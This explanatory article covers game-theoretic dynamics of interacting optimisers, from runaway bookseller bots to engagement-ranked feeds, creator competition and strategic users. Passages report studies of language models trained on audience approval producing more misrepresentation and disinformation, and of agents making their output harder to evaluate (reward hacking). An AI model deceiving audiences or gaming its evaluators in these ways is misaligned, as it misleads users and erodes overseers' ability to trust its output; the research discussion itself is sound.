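# Where optimising systems settle when each pursues its own metric

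## How two optimising systems can come to rest

An optimising system is a program, model or organisation that keeps changing its behaviour to raise a score, called its metric. Such systems often act on each other. A social-media feed ranks posts by the attention they draw, while the people who make the posts study the ranking. Two retailers' pricing programs respond to each other's prices. A hospital's billing software deals with an insurer's claims software. Each side's adjustment changes the conditions for the other, which then adjusts in turn, creating a loop. Most of the terms for describing where such a loop ends up come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other parties' choices. Whether the loop settles is a separate question from how the people affected fare. Those people include everyone who bears the outcome, even if no metric counts them.

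A simple loop of this kind ran on Amazon in the spring of 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a postdoc in his Berkeley biology laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, and they doubled roughly every three days. On April 18 the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping. Then somebody noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23,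 followed by bordeebook's to $134.97. Under the same two rules, about 51 more daily rounds would have returned the book to its peak price.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen suspected that Bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better feedback record to sell the book at a markup, though it would first have to buy one elsewhere. Either pricing rule makes sense if the rival's price stays fixed. When both rules run together, the price can rest only at zero, and any positive price keeps rising because the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1. This did little harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy for $35.54. A loop that settles at a state that is bad for people is easier to miss, but a little algebra can reveal it.

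### A street with two loudspeakers

Picture two shops on one street, each with a program that sets the volume of the music at its door. Call the programs A and B and their volumes x and y, neither of which can go below zero. A's metric, some blend of extra custom and running costs, is

x(1 + 0.5y) − x²/2.

The 0.5y term couples the two shops. When B is loud, turning up A's music raises A's score more, because quiet music goes unheard. The x²/2 term is the penalty for volume. For any given y, A's score rises with x and then falls, peaking where the marginal gain from volume, 1 + 0.5y, equals the marginal penalty, x. A's best response, the volume that maximises its score given B's volume, is therefore x = 1 + 0.5y. B's metric has the same form, y(1 + 0.8x) − y²/2, so its best response is y = 1 + 0.8x.

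The people affected live upstairs, and neither metric includes their welfare. One tune does not bother them, but two clashing tunes do, so let their welfare be 10 − xy. Both shops start at volume 1. Every evening, each program sets its volume to the best response to the other's volume the evening before.

| Evening | x | y | A's score | B's score | Residents' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 9.00 |
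| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.73 | 2.34 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 5.82 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.52 | 2.54 | 3.58 | 4.71 |
| Limit | 2.5 | 3 | 3.13 | 4.50 | 2.50 |

The volumes gradually approach x = 2.5 and y = 3. This pair is a fixed point, meaning that the systems' own updates leave it unchanged, since 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3. Each shop's dashboard would have shown steady improvement throughout, while the residents lost 6.5 of their original 9.

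A fixed point is stable when the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose A's volume, x, is set one unit too high. B responds with a volume 0.8 too high, and A then responds with one that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 too high. The next round reduces the error to 0.16, and it soon becomes inaudible. The street's fixed point is stable because each round multiplies the error by 0.5 × 0.8, which is below 1. The booksellers' multipliers did not meet this condition. Loops with more systems, delays or curved responses need more general convergence theorems, though much of the intuition about errors shrinking or growing each round still applies.

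Raising A's 0.5 to 1.3 makes the product 1.04, and the volumes grow without limit. From the same start they go to (2.3, 1.8), then (3.34, 2.84), then about (4.69, 3.67), by which time the residents' welfare is already below zero. After a hundred evenings x is around 358. The equations still have a solution, x = −57.5 and y = −45, but a loudspeaker can't play at a negative volume, so the loop has no point at which it can settle.

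Real amplifiers have a maximum. If it is 10, the runaway street settles at x = 10 and y = 9, and the programs return either dial to its setting if it is moved slightly. The residents' welfare there is −80. If the maximum is 2, both shops settle at 2 and the residents' welfare is 6, far better than the 2.5 they had on the original street, where the loop came to rest without a limit. Eisen remarked that the booksellers' programs lacked a "built-in sanity check". Such a check guarantees that the climb ends, but how people fare when it does depends on where the limit is set.

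### Nash equilibrium, with and without dice

The resting point of the original street is also a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no system can raise its own score by changing only its own behaviour. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined the idea using lists that contain one strategy for each player. One list "counters" another if each of its strategies earns its player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies in the second list. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point of best-responding. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give a plainer check, the announcement test, which a set of strategies passes if nobody would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at once. Volumes of 2.5 and 3 pass this test, but volumes of 1 and 1 fail because A could raise its score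 from 1 to 1.125 by moving to 1.5.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't take into account anyone outside the game, and it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the players either. In the prisoner's dilemma, which began as an experiment at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both cooperated. Holt and Roth also describe how American appellate judges reached such an outcome step by step. Each judge tried to hire law clerks just before the others did, until they were making offers to students two years in advance, based on first-year grades. Judges and students had to decide with too little information, but a judge who waited alone would have lost the good candidates.

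Some games have no resting state in which each system makes a fixed choice. Suppose a tax inspector chooses whether to audit a filer, who chooses whether to cheat. Cheating earns the filer 1 if there is no audit and costs 4 if there is one, while honesty brings 0 either way. An audit costs the inspector 1, and catching a cheat earns the inspector 10. If the inspector always audits, the filer stays honest. The inspector then stops auditing because there is no cheating to catch, the filer starts cheating, and the audits resume. This cycle never ends if each keeps switching to its best response. The game does have a mixed equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which systems choose at random with fixed probabilities. The inspector audits with probability 1/5, and the filer cheats with probability 1/10. At those rates, the filer expects 0 from either cheating or honesty and the inspector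 is indifferent about auditing, so neither can gain by changing alone.

Nash used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. His result doesn't cover the runaway street, where volume has no maximum and each program therefore has infinitely many options. It also doesn't show how to reach an equilibrium. The inspector and the filer have one, but they never reach it if each simply best-responds to the other. Holt and Roth report that in laboratory experiments with people, behaviour converges quickly on the equilibrium in some games, while in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long people play. It is safest to treat a Nash equilibrium as a candidate for where a loop might rest, and to check its stability separately.

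There may also be more than one equilibrium. Nash noted that in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes a simulated seven-player game with exactly three equilibria in fixed choices, each with a different total welfare. The joint choice with the highest total welfare was not one of the three, so even a perfect method for picking among them would have fallen short of it.

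### When one side commits first

The two shops moved at the same time, but often one side goes first. For example, a platform publishes its rules or a venue posts its price, and everyone else responds. Economists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, and the order of moves can matter a great deal.

Suppose A's owner can fix A's volume permanently and knows that B will respond with y = 1 + 0.8x. Substituting this response into A's metric gives 1.5x − 0.1x², which peaks at x = 7.5. B responds with 7. A's score rises from about 3.1 to 5.6 and B's from 4.5 to 24.5, while the residents' welfare falls from 2.5 to −42.5. Both metrics are unchanged, but A's choice now takes into account that raising its own volume makes B louder, which in turn makes a high volume more rewarding for A. The outcome also depends on A's commitment being real. A's best response to a volume of 7 is only 4.5,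 so if the owner went back to adjusting every evening, the volumes would gradually return to 2.5 and 3.

Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *AI-Farol*, study a leader that is itself still learning. They start from the El Farol problem, in which people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full, and add a program that sets the bar's prices. After some weeks of low attendance, the program cuts the price. The bar then gets uncomfortably crowded, some customers stay home the next week, and the program, whose only input is the bar's receipts, cuts the price again. They argue that slow learning on both sides tends towards an approximate equilibrium, while fast mutual adaptation can keep the pair oscillating indefinitely. They support the model with simulations of sixteen pairings of customer and bar algorithms, but acknowledge that they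 have no convergence theorem. They also usefully separate the question of whether the two sides coordinate efficiently from the question of which side keeps the gains.

### How bad is the resting state?

Here, an equilibrium counts as harmful if it leaves the people affected worse off than a named, reachable alternative. The alternative must be named because almost any state looks poor beside an unspecified ideal. On the street with two loudspeakers, the natural comparison is volumes of 1 and 1, the level each shop would choose if the other were silent. This alternative is reachable, since the shops played at those volumes on the first evening. The residents had 9 then, and they have 2.5 at the equilibrium.

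A common summary figure is the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total welfare divided by the total welfare at the worst equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) credits the definition to the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. A value of 1 means that uncoordinated choice loses no welfare. For the residents, the best possible total is 10, with one shop silent, so the price of anarchy is 10 / 2.5 = 4. The ratio has no upper limit in general. In a two-neighbourhood example from *Cities at Play* (2026), it equals (1 + δ)/2δ, where δ is a small number that sets how pleasant the neighbourhoods are. With δ at 0.01, the ratio is about 50. That example has only one equilibrium, and residents who keep moving to wherever suits them best can only end up there.

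The price of anarchy depends on whose welfare is counted and where the zero point is set, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the welfare figures behind it. Adding the two shops' scores to the residents' welfare gives a total of 10.1 at equilibrium against a best possible 11.4, a price of anarchy of 1.13, for the same street and the same noise. Writing the residents' welfare as 110 − xy lowers their ratio from 4 to 1.07, again with no change in the noise. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper about traffic control, proposes a version that uses savings in cost instead of the costs themselves, so that rescaling or shifting the costs doesn't change the result.

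### Goodhart's law and the second optimiser

An optimiser can do damage by itself. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers try to steer by it. The popular version is broader: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In both versions, the trouble comes from the gap between a metric and the goal it stands for. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, describes researchers who looked for predictors of stroke and found colonoscopies and accidental injuries among the strongest. Their data recorded who had received a diagnosis, so the model had mostly learned to identify people who often see doctors. People also begin to work on a score once it carries rewards. Thomas notes that essay-grading software gave good marks to computer-generated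 gibberish full of sophisticated words. Gaming is effort that raises a metric without giving people what the metric stands for.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

- **Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise. If goal and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a candidate 4 points above average on the metric is on average only 2 above on the goal.
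- **Extremal.** The relationship holds in the ordinary range and breaks outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design.
- **Causal.** Acting on the metric changes what it measures. Build enough windmills where the wind is strong and the wind there weakens.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with different goals reacts to the metric. The stock example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

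How much harm this does depends on the gap between the metric and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between metric and goal occur. The strong form is favoured when the distribution of these discrepancies has a long tail.

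A second optimiser adjusts to the first, and keeps adjusting for as long as the first does, whereas the wind does not adjust to a windmill that slows it. The loudspeaker example shows how much harm this adds. If B stays at volume 1 while A optimises, A settles at 1.5 and the residents lose 0.5. If A stays at 1 while B optimises, B settles at 1.8 and the residents lose 0.8. When both respond to each other, the residents lose 6.5, five times the sum of those two losses. Testing either program against a recording of the other shop's past volumes would therefore miss most of the damage.

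Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Developers usually train and test a system against a fixed world, but after deployment other parties respond to it, and good performance becomes "an equilibrium property of the coupled system". They imagine a Friday evening on which rival reservation programs make phantom bookings, restaurants' programs overbook in response, and pricing programs treat the bookings as real demand, leaving diners with full listings and empty tables. The scenario is invented and the paper is more argument than measurement, but its central claim is plausible: the harder a system exploits a past regularity, the faster others adapt and the sooner the regularity disappears. A single predictive model can also change what it predicts, as when a published election forecast may affect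 who turns out to vote. Researchers call a model performatively stable when it is still the best fit to the data its own use produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes agents that each push a shared quantity by an amount that would be safe alone, but together push it past a threshold. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions each see only their local catch until the whole stock collapses. Manheim cites the Amazon book as proof that two very simple bots are enough to create runaway dynamics. But he counts something as a multi-agent failure only when one of the agents hurts its own outcome. The quiet street with two loudspeakers would not qualify, because both shops are doing well by their own metrics.

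An optimising system can change how well it is measured. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contrasts two regimes. In the Goodhart regime, an agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluator scores, and the evaluator can improve the outcome by scoring more things. In the Campbell regime, the agent also works to make its output harder to assess accurately, so the evaluator's coverage shrinks as the agent improves. The paper offers this as a conjecture, with partial analysis but no proof.

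## Engagement-ranked feeds and the creators who supply them

On a social-media feed, the evaluator is a ranking program, and the agents seeking a good score are the creators who supply the posts. The program's metric is engagement, a tally of clicks, watch time, comments and reposts, and the program promotes the posts with the highest expected score. A creator's metric is exposure, since views bring income and followers. Careful work raises engagement, but so do misleading headlines and insults, which are usually easier to produce. The people affected are the users, who like the careful work and tolerate the rest only up to a point.

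### Two creators and one prize

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a game-theoretic model of this loop. Each of two or more creators makes one item, choosing its quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g. A user then arrives. The platform sets aside any item that would give this user negative utility, because the user would rather leave than consume it, and recommends whichever remaining item has the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1. Every creator pays for production, whether or not the item finds a user. In the leading example, all the relationships are linear:

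- user's utility = q − g/t + a
- engagement = q + g
- creator's cost = q + kg

Here t is the user's tolerance of gaming, and a is the utility of an item made with no effort. A unit of gaming costs k, which is at least 0 and below 1, so gaming is always the cheaper way to raise engagement. On Twitter, for example, q might stand for fact-checking, which takes time, and g for offensive wording, which takes a few keystrokes.

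The model is easiest to solve with two creators, one type of user, free gaming (k = 0) and a positive a. Since gaming is free and raises engagement, a creator who has chosen quality q adds it until the user is about to leave, at g = t(q + a), where the user's utility is zero. Engagement is then (1 + t)q + ta, which rises with q partly because higher quality allows more gaming before the user leaves. The higher-quality item therefore wins.

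In the remaining contest, both creators pay for their quality, but only the better one collects the prize. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If one creator's quality is 0.4, the other can win with 0.41, and the first then does better at 0.42. Once quality reaches 1, the creator who is behind does better to drop to 0. The leader can then save money by dropping to just above 0, and the cycle repeats. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which both creators draw their quality at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Against such a rival, an item of quality q wins with probability q and costs q. Every choice in that range therefore has an expected profit of zero, and neither creator can gain by changing alone.

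The user gets the better of the two draws, which has an average quality of 2/3, but the user's welfare is 0 because the gaming cancels the whole benefit. Welfare is also 0 at every step of the bidding cycle, provided that both creators keep their free gaming at the user's limit, so the harm does not depend on whether the loop settles.

Two other ranking rules are useful for comparison. If the platform chooses at random among the items the user would accept, creators gain nothing from effort, so both supply items with no quality and no gaming, and the user's welfare is a. If the platform ranks by quality alone, creators no longer gain from gaming, quality is again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and welfare is 2/3 + a. With t = 1 and a = 0.5, the results are as follows.

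| Ranking rule | Average quality shown | Average engagement | User welfare | Each creator's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |

These figures agree with the general theorems of Immorlica and colleagues, who derive an equilibrium for each rule. They prove that when there is one type of user and a is above 0, engagement ranking always gives users less than random recommendation does. (If a is zero or negative, both rules leave users with nothing.) Engagement ranking therefore produces a harmful equilibrium, and any platform could do better by showing posts at random. Ranking by quality is harder because a platform often cannot observe quality directly.

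If creators' profits count equally with the user's utility, random recommendation comes out ahead of quality ranking, by 1.5 to 1.17, because creators compete away their whole income under quality ranking.

### Costlier gaming, lower quality

Immorlica and colleagues prove that in their linear example, with one type of user, making the ranking harder to game strictly lowers the average quality of what users consume. A platform might do this in the hope of improving matters, for instance by keeping its ranking formula secret.

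Making gaming costly can lower the quality users see, because a competitive item needs both quality and gaming. Each extra unit of quality allows t more units of gaming before the user leaves. Together, these cost the creator 1 when gaming is free and 1 + kt when each unit of gaming costs k. The prize is still 1, so creators put in less quality. Sometimes they put in none and rely on moderate gaming. With t = 1 and a = 0.5, the average quality shown falls from 0.67 when gaming is free to 0.56 at k = 0.1 and 0.28 at k = 0.5.

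Immorlica and colleagues take this as a reason for platforms to publish their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would then spend less effort working out how to game them. But in the same example, user welfare is 0 when gaming is free and about 0.01 when k is 0.5. Openness brings better posts but also more gaming, and users are no better off.

Engagement ranking can reduce quality when users differ in how much gaming they tolerate. Suppose there are N types of user with widely spaced tolerances, and gaming is free for creators. An item with enough gaming to win the tolerant users drives the others away, so each creator in effect aims at one type and can hope to win only about one user in N. Creators therefore expect a smaller reward and invest less in quality. In one constructed example, the average quality consumed is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared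 with 2/3 when items are ranked by quality.

With enough such types, engagement ranking can bring in less engagement than quality ranking, so the platform does worse by its own metric. As in the example of the street with two loudspeakers, a test against past data would miss this loss, because it comes from posts that creators no longer make. The result depends on users being different. With only one type, engagement ranking always brings in at least as much engagement as quality ranking. Immorlica and colleagues also construct cases with two fairly similar types in which engagement ranking leaves users better off than random recommendation does.

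### Anger and favourites on Twitter

The model predicts that gaming and quality should rise together from post to post, because users accept heavy gaming only in high-quality items. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on survey responses that Milli and co-authors had collected for an audit of Twitter's engagement ranking. The 1,730 participants answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and, for comparison, the top ten in a chronological feed. As a proxy for gaming, Immorlica and colleagues used the reader's rating of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, and for quality they used the number of favourites, Twitter's "heart" reactions. The table gives the rank correlations between the two measures, which can range from −1 to 1.

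| Feed | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All of these are positive but weak, and all but the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale in different ways, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

A more serious difficulty is that favourites are themselves a form of engagement. Angry tweets may collect more favourites because anger provokes reactions, which would produce the same correlation even if quality played no part. This explanation is more plausible because many other emotions, including pleasant ones, also go with more favourites, and cheerful tweets are unlikely to be a case of gaming. Emotional tweets may get more reactions of every kind.

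The data also cannot show that the ranking made anyone write angrily. The tweeters in either feed were writing for the same platform, and among political tweets the correlation is higher in the chronological feed. The test's main limitation is that it measures how posts vary, not user welfare. It is compatible with the model's most worrying claim, that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendation, but gives it little direct support.

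### Language models trained to win an audience

Creators in the clickbait model choose to game the metric. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether gaming can also appear without anyone choosing it, when a language model learns from what an audience prefers. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

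Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters. The published sample biographies include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up Shakespearean actor. For each source text, the model in training wrote two versions, and every character explained its thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the version most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other version. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict each character's comments.

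The trained models generally outperformed their untrained counterparts, winning up to 57.5% of the audience's choices, although Qwen's sales pitches barely improved. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check every output for misconduct, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Task and check | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
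|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

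Most of the rates rose, but the paper's headline percentages make the changes look larger than they are. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times and its rates ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider spread than the supposed effect.

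Some of the paired headline figures also come from different experiments. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14.0% rise in deception, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception from text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The social-media figures do come from a single model and method.

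The labels also need careful reading. The disinformation check tests only whether a text contains numbers or quantitative claims that are missing from its source. In one example, a post about a bombing in Quetta gave 80 deaths where the article had at least 78. The populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back", which can be sincere. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and mostly agreed with them, but less so on unsafe encouragement.

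El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a town or the country. The gains in approval held up. Compared with the untrained models, populism rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The increases in populism and misrepresentation therefore look like the more dependable results.

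They also tested one trained Llama model's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants made 925 choices between its pitches and the untrained model's, and preferred the trained model's 56.2% of the time, close to the result with simulated customers. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, though each person made about 24 of them. The participants also chose from descriptions alone, whereas real customers can find out that a case isn't silicone and return it.

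The experiment provides more limited evidence about where a loop settles. It measures only the first step, because each model went through its training data once while the audience stayed the same and no rival adapted. The characters also had to choose one of the two versions, whereas in the clickbait model the user's freedom to leave limits gaming. Because the experiment compares the trained models only with untrained ones, it is unclear how much of the change came from the audience's taste and how much from fine-tuning itself. A control model trained on randomly chosen versions would help to separate the two.

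The study shows that an instruction to be truthful is weak protection when a model is trained to win approval. Providers can refuse some of this training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task for GPT-4o-mini but accepted the sales and social-media tasks.

### Paying creators for satisfied users

In the clickbait model, a view earns the creator the same amount whether the user loved the item or almost left. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when creators earn more for satisfying users more. In its model, creators choose what kind of content to make. The platform shows each user the K most relevant items, and the user picks one, with some randomness. The creator's reward is the utility the user gets from the chosen item, so the creators' rewards add up to total user welfare.

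Under these conditions, the price of anarchy is always below 2, so users always get more than half of the best possible welfare. Some welfare can still be lost. Suppose two creators share 100 sports fans, who each get a utility of 1 from sports content, while 40 travel fans have nothing to watch. Each creator earns 50 from sports and would earn only 40 from travel, so neither switches, and total welfare is 100 when it could be 140.

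Paying creators for exposure can be much worse. Imagine 100 casual users who each get 0.01 units of satisfaction from generic videos, and 10 enthusiasts who each get 1 unit from specialist videos and nothing from generic ones. One creator can make only generic videos, the other can make either kind, and the platform shows each user one video. If pay depends on views, the second creator also makes generic videos, because half the audience brings 55 views and the enthusiasts alone would bring 10. Total welfare is then 1. If pay depends on satisfaction, specialist videos earn 10 and generic ones 0.5, so the second creator serves the enthusiasts and total welfare is 11. The price of anarchy when pay depends on views is therefore 11, and it grows without limit as the casual users' satisfaction approaches zero. Yao and colleagues use a similar pair of audiences to prove that the loss from rewarding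 exposure can be arbitrarily large.

When creators are rewarded for user satisfaction, longer lists of recommendations lower the upper limit on the price of anarchy, though slowly. At one fairly low level of randomness in users' choices, the limit is 2.00 for a single recommendation, 1.84 for five and about 1.54 for a hundred. In simulations at the same level, the worst ratios were 1.72 for one recommendation and 1.42 for five.

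The guarantee can hold even if the loop never settles. When creators learn by trial and error, it covers average welfare over time, provided that each creator does about as well in the long run as their best single choice would have done in hindsight. A feed can therefore keep shifting for years without losing more than this limited share of its possible welfare.

The outcome depends on how the platform measures satisfaction. Yao and colleagues assume that it knows how relevant each item is to each user, and they call the resulting reward "user engagement". Creators in their model can raise this reward only by pleasing users. In the clickbait model, creators can raise engagement without raising satisfaction, so a platform that paid them for raw engagement could not be sure they were pleasing users. If it could pay for satisfaction instead, a creator who used as much clickbait as the user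 would tolerate would earn nothing.

### Steering creators through the recommender

Even with the right reward, creators may not reach a good equilibrium. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five creators and five users whose tastes form a cross, one at the centre and four at the outer points. Welfare is highest when each creator serves a different user, and this arrangement is also a Nash equilibrium. But creators who know little about the audience tend to make small changes and keep those that increase their reward. In a simulation, two of the five ended up competing for the central user, and a third ended up between two outer users, serving neither well. No small change looked worthwhile, so the system settled away from the good equilibrium. When the platform halved the reward for serving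 the central user, the creators spread out.

The general method gives more weight to users who get little from the feed and less to those already satisfied, then repeats the adjustment as creators respond. A platform can apply these weights to creators' pay or change how many creators' items compete for each user's attention.

Yao and colleagues tested the second approach for three weeks on a large short-video platform. They set up two groups, each with 3% of the platform's creators and 3% of its users, and showed users only videos from creators in their own group. Normally the platform matches a user only with the most relevant 1% of new videos. In the test group, it relaxed this threshold for types of user whose likes per view had recently dropped. Overall, likes per view rose by 1.13% relative to the control group, and users watched videos on 0.71% more topics. The largest user types gained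 less than most of the smaller ones.

Keeping the groups apart is a strength, because it lets creators respond without affecting the control group. But likes per view is an engagement metric, so the result does not show that users were better off. The new threshold also changed what users saw from the first day, which may explain more of the gain than any change in what creators made. Creators do seem to have responded slowly. Among those with more than 1,000 followers, the number active each day was 0.2% below the control group's in the first week, 0.24% above it in the second and 0.48% above it in the third.

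Creators also decide how much to make. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who each have a fixed speciality and choose only how often to post. This game always has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, and many ordinary learning rules lead to it, so posting rates are likely to settle there. However, accurate recommendations can discourage creators from posting.

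In a simple example, a user gets satisfaction of 1 from each of the first creator's posts and 0 from each of the second's, and every post takes the same effort to make. If the platform treats both creators' posts alike, the user's average satisfaction is 0.5 and the creators together produce 0.5, in suitable units. If it favours each of the first creator's posts by nine to one, average satisfaction rises to 0.9 but total production falls to 0.18, because the second creator has little to gain from posting and the first can keep most of the traffic without much work.

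Yao and colleagues cite two field studies that fit this account. In one, creators on a video platform made significantly more videos after the platform boosted their exposure, with no loss of quality. In the other, a recommendation strategy based on popularity increased viewing but could reduce production. Whether users lose depends on how much they value a larger supply, a weight that the platform sets in the model.

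A recommender also shapes content through its estimates of each user's tastes. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, examine regularisation, a standard technique that pulls estimates towards zero so that they don't fit random noise. A platform usually has less evidence about a user's minority tastes, so strong regularisation shrinks its estimates of those tastes the most and makes users look more alike. This can be useful if the available content never changes, because a user who mainly likes popular material will get it more reliably when the platform ignores noisy signs of other interests.

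Creators who adapt aim at the platform's estimate of the user, so errors in that estimate affect what they make. Suppose that a user's true tastes are 0.8 for popular content and 0.6 for niche content, and that the platform has observed nine popular items and one niche item. Without noise or regularisation, the estimate is exact, creators match it, and the user's utility is 1. At a regularisation strength of 10, the estimate favours popular content so heavily that creators mostly abandon the niche element, and utility drops to about 0.88. If creators kept their original items, the user would get a popular one, worth 0.8, at either setting. Adaptation therefore helps the user in this example, and it helps more when the estimate is accurate.

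Wang and colleagues prove that when there are many creators and the noise is large enough, the best regularisation for users who prefer popular content is weaker if creators compete than if content is fixed. Their simulations with film ratings and Amazon video reviews agree with this result in every setting they tried. They have not tested it on a live platform, and the creators in their model cannot use clickbait. They also treat a user's recorded behaviour as true taste plus random noise, although some users deliberately change what they click to influence their feed.

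## Recommender systems and users who adapt to them

Users adapt to a platform, just as creators do, when they skip a video they would enjoy for fear of getting many more like it. They want a good feed over the coming weeks, while the platform usually optimises for engagement and treats each click as a sign of taste. Users and the platform adapt to each other, and users are also the people affected by the result.

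### Clicking with tomorrow's feed in mind

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the interaction between platform and user as a repeated game in which the platform first commits to an algorithm. The platform has a short list of user models, such as "clicks only on horror", and assigns a probability to each. In every round it recommends an item, sees how the user responds, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Over time its belief settles on the model that best fits the user's clicks, even if none fits exactly.

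The user knows the algorithm and chooses a rule for clicking. A naive user clicks on whatever is enjoyable now. A strategic user works out where the platform's belief will settle under each rule, then picks the rule that leads to the best feed.

The main example is a film service, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user enjoys eight of the horror films and six of the comedies. The platform earns 1 per click. The user gains 1 by clicking on an enjoyable film and loses 1 by clicking on a bad one. The platform has three user models: horror only, comedy only, and both. It recommends films in proportion to the estimated chance of a click, except that 2% of the time it picks a film at random.

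A user who clicks on everything enjoyable gets the "both" label and an unselective feed, in which 14 films out of 20 are worth a click. Both sides then average 0.70 per recommendation. A single comedy click is enough, because the horror-only model gives it zero probability. If the user clicks only on good horror films, the feed becomes 99% horror and both sides average 0.79. The user loses almost nothing by ignoring the six good comedies, since comedies hardly ever appear.

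Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting the platform never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one, as long as it keeps the same algorithm. The result depends on the platform and the user having nearly the same interests. If comedies brought in more advertising money than horror films, the platform could earn less from a strategic user.

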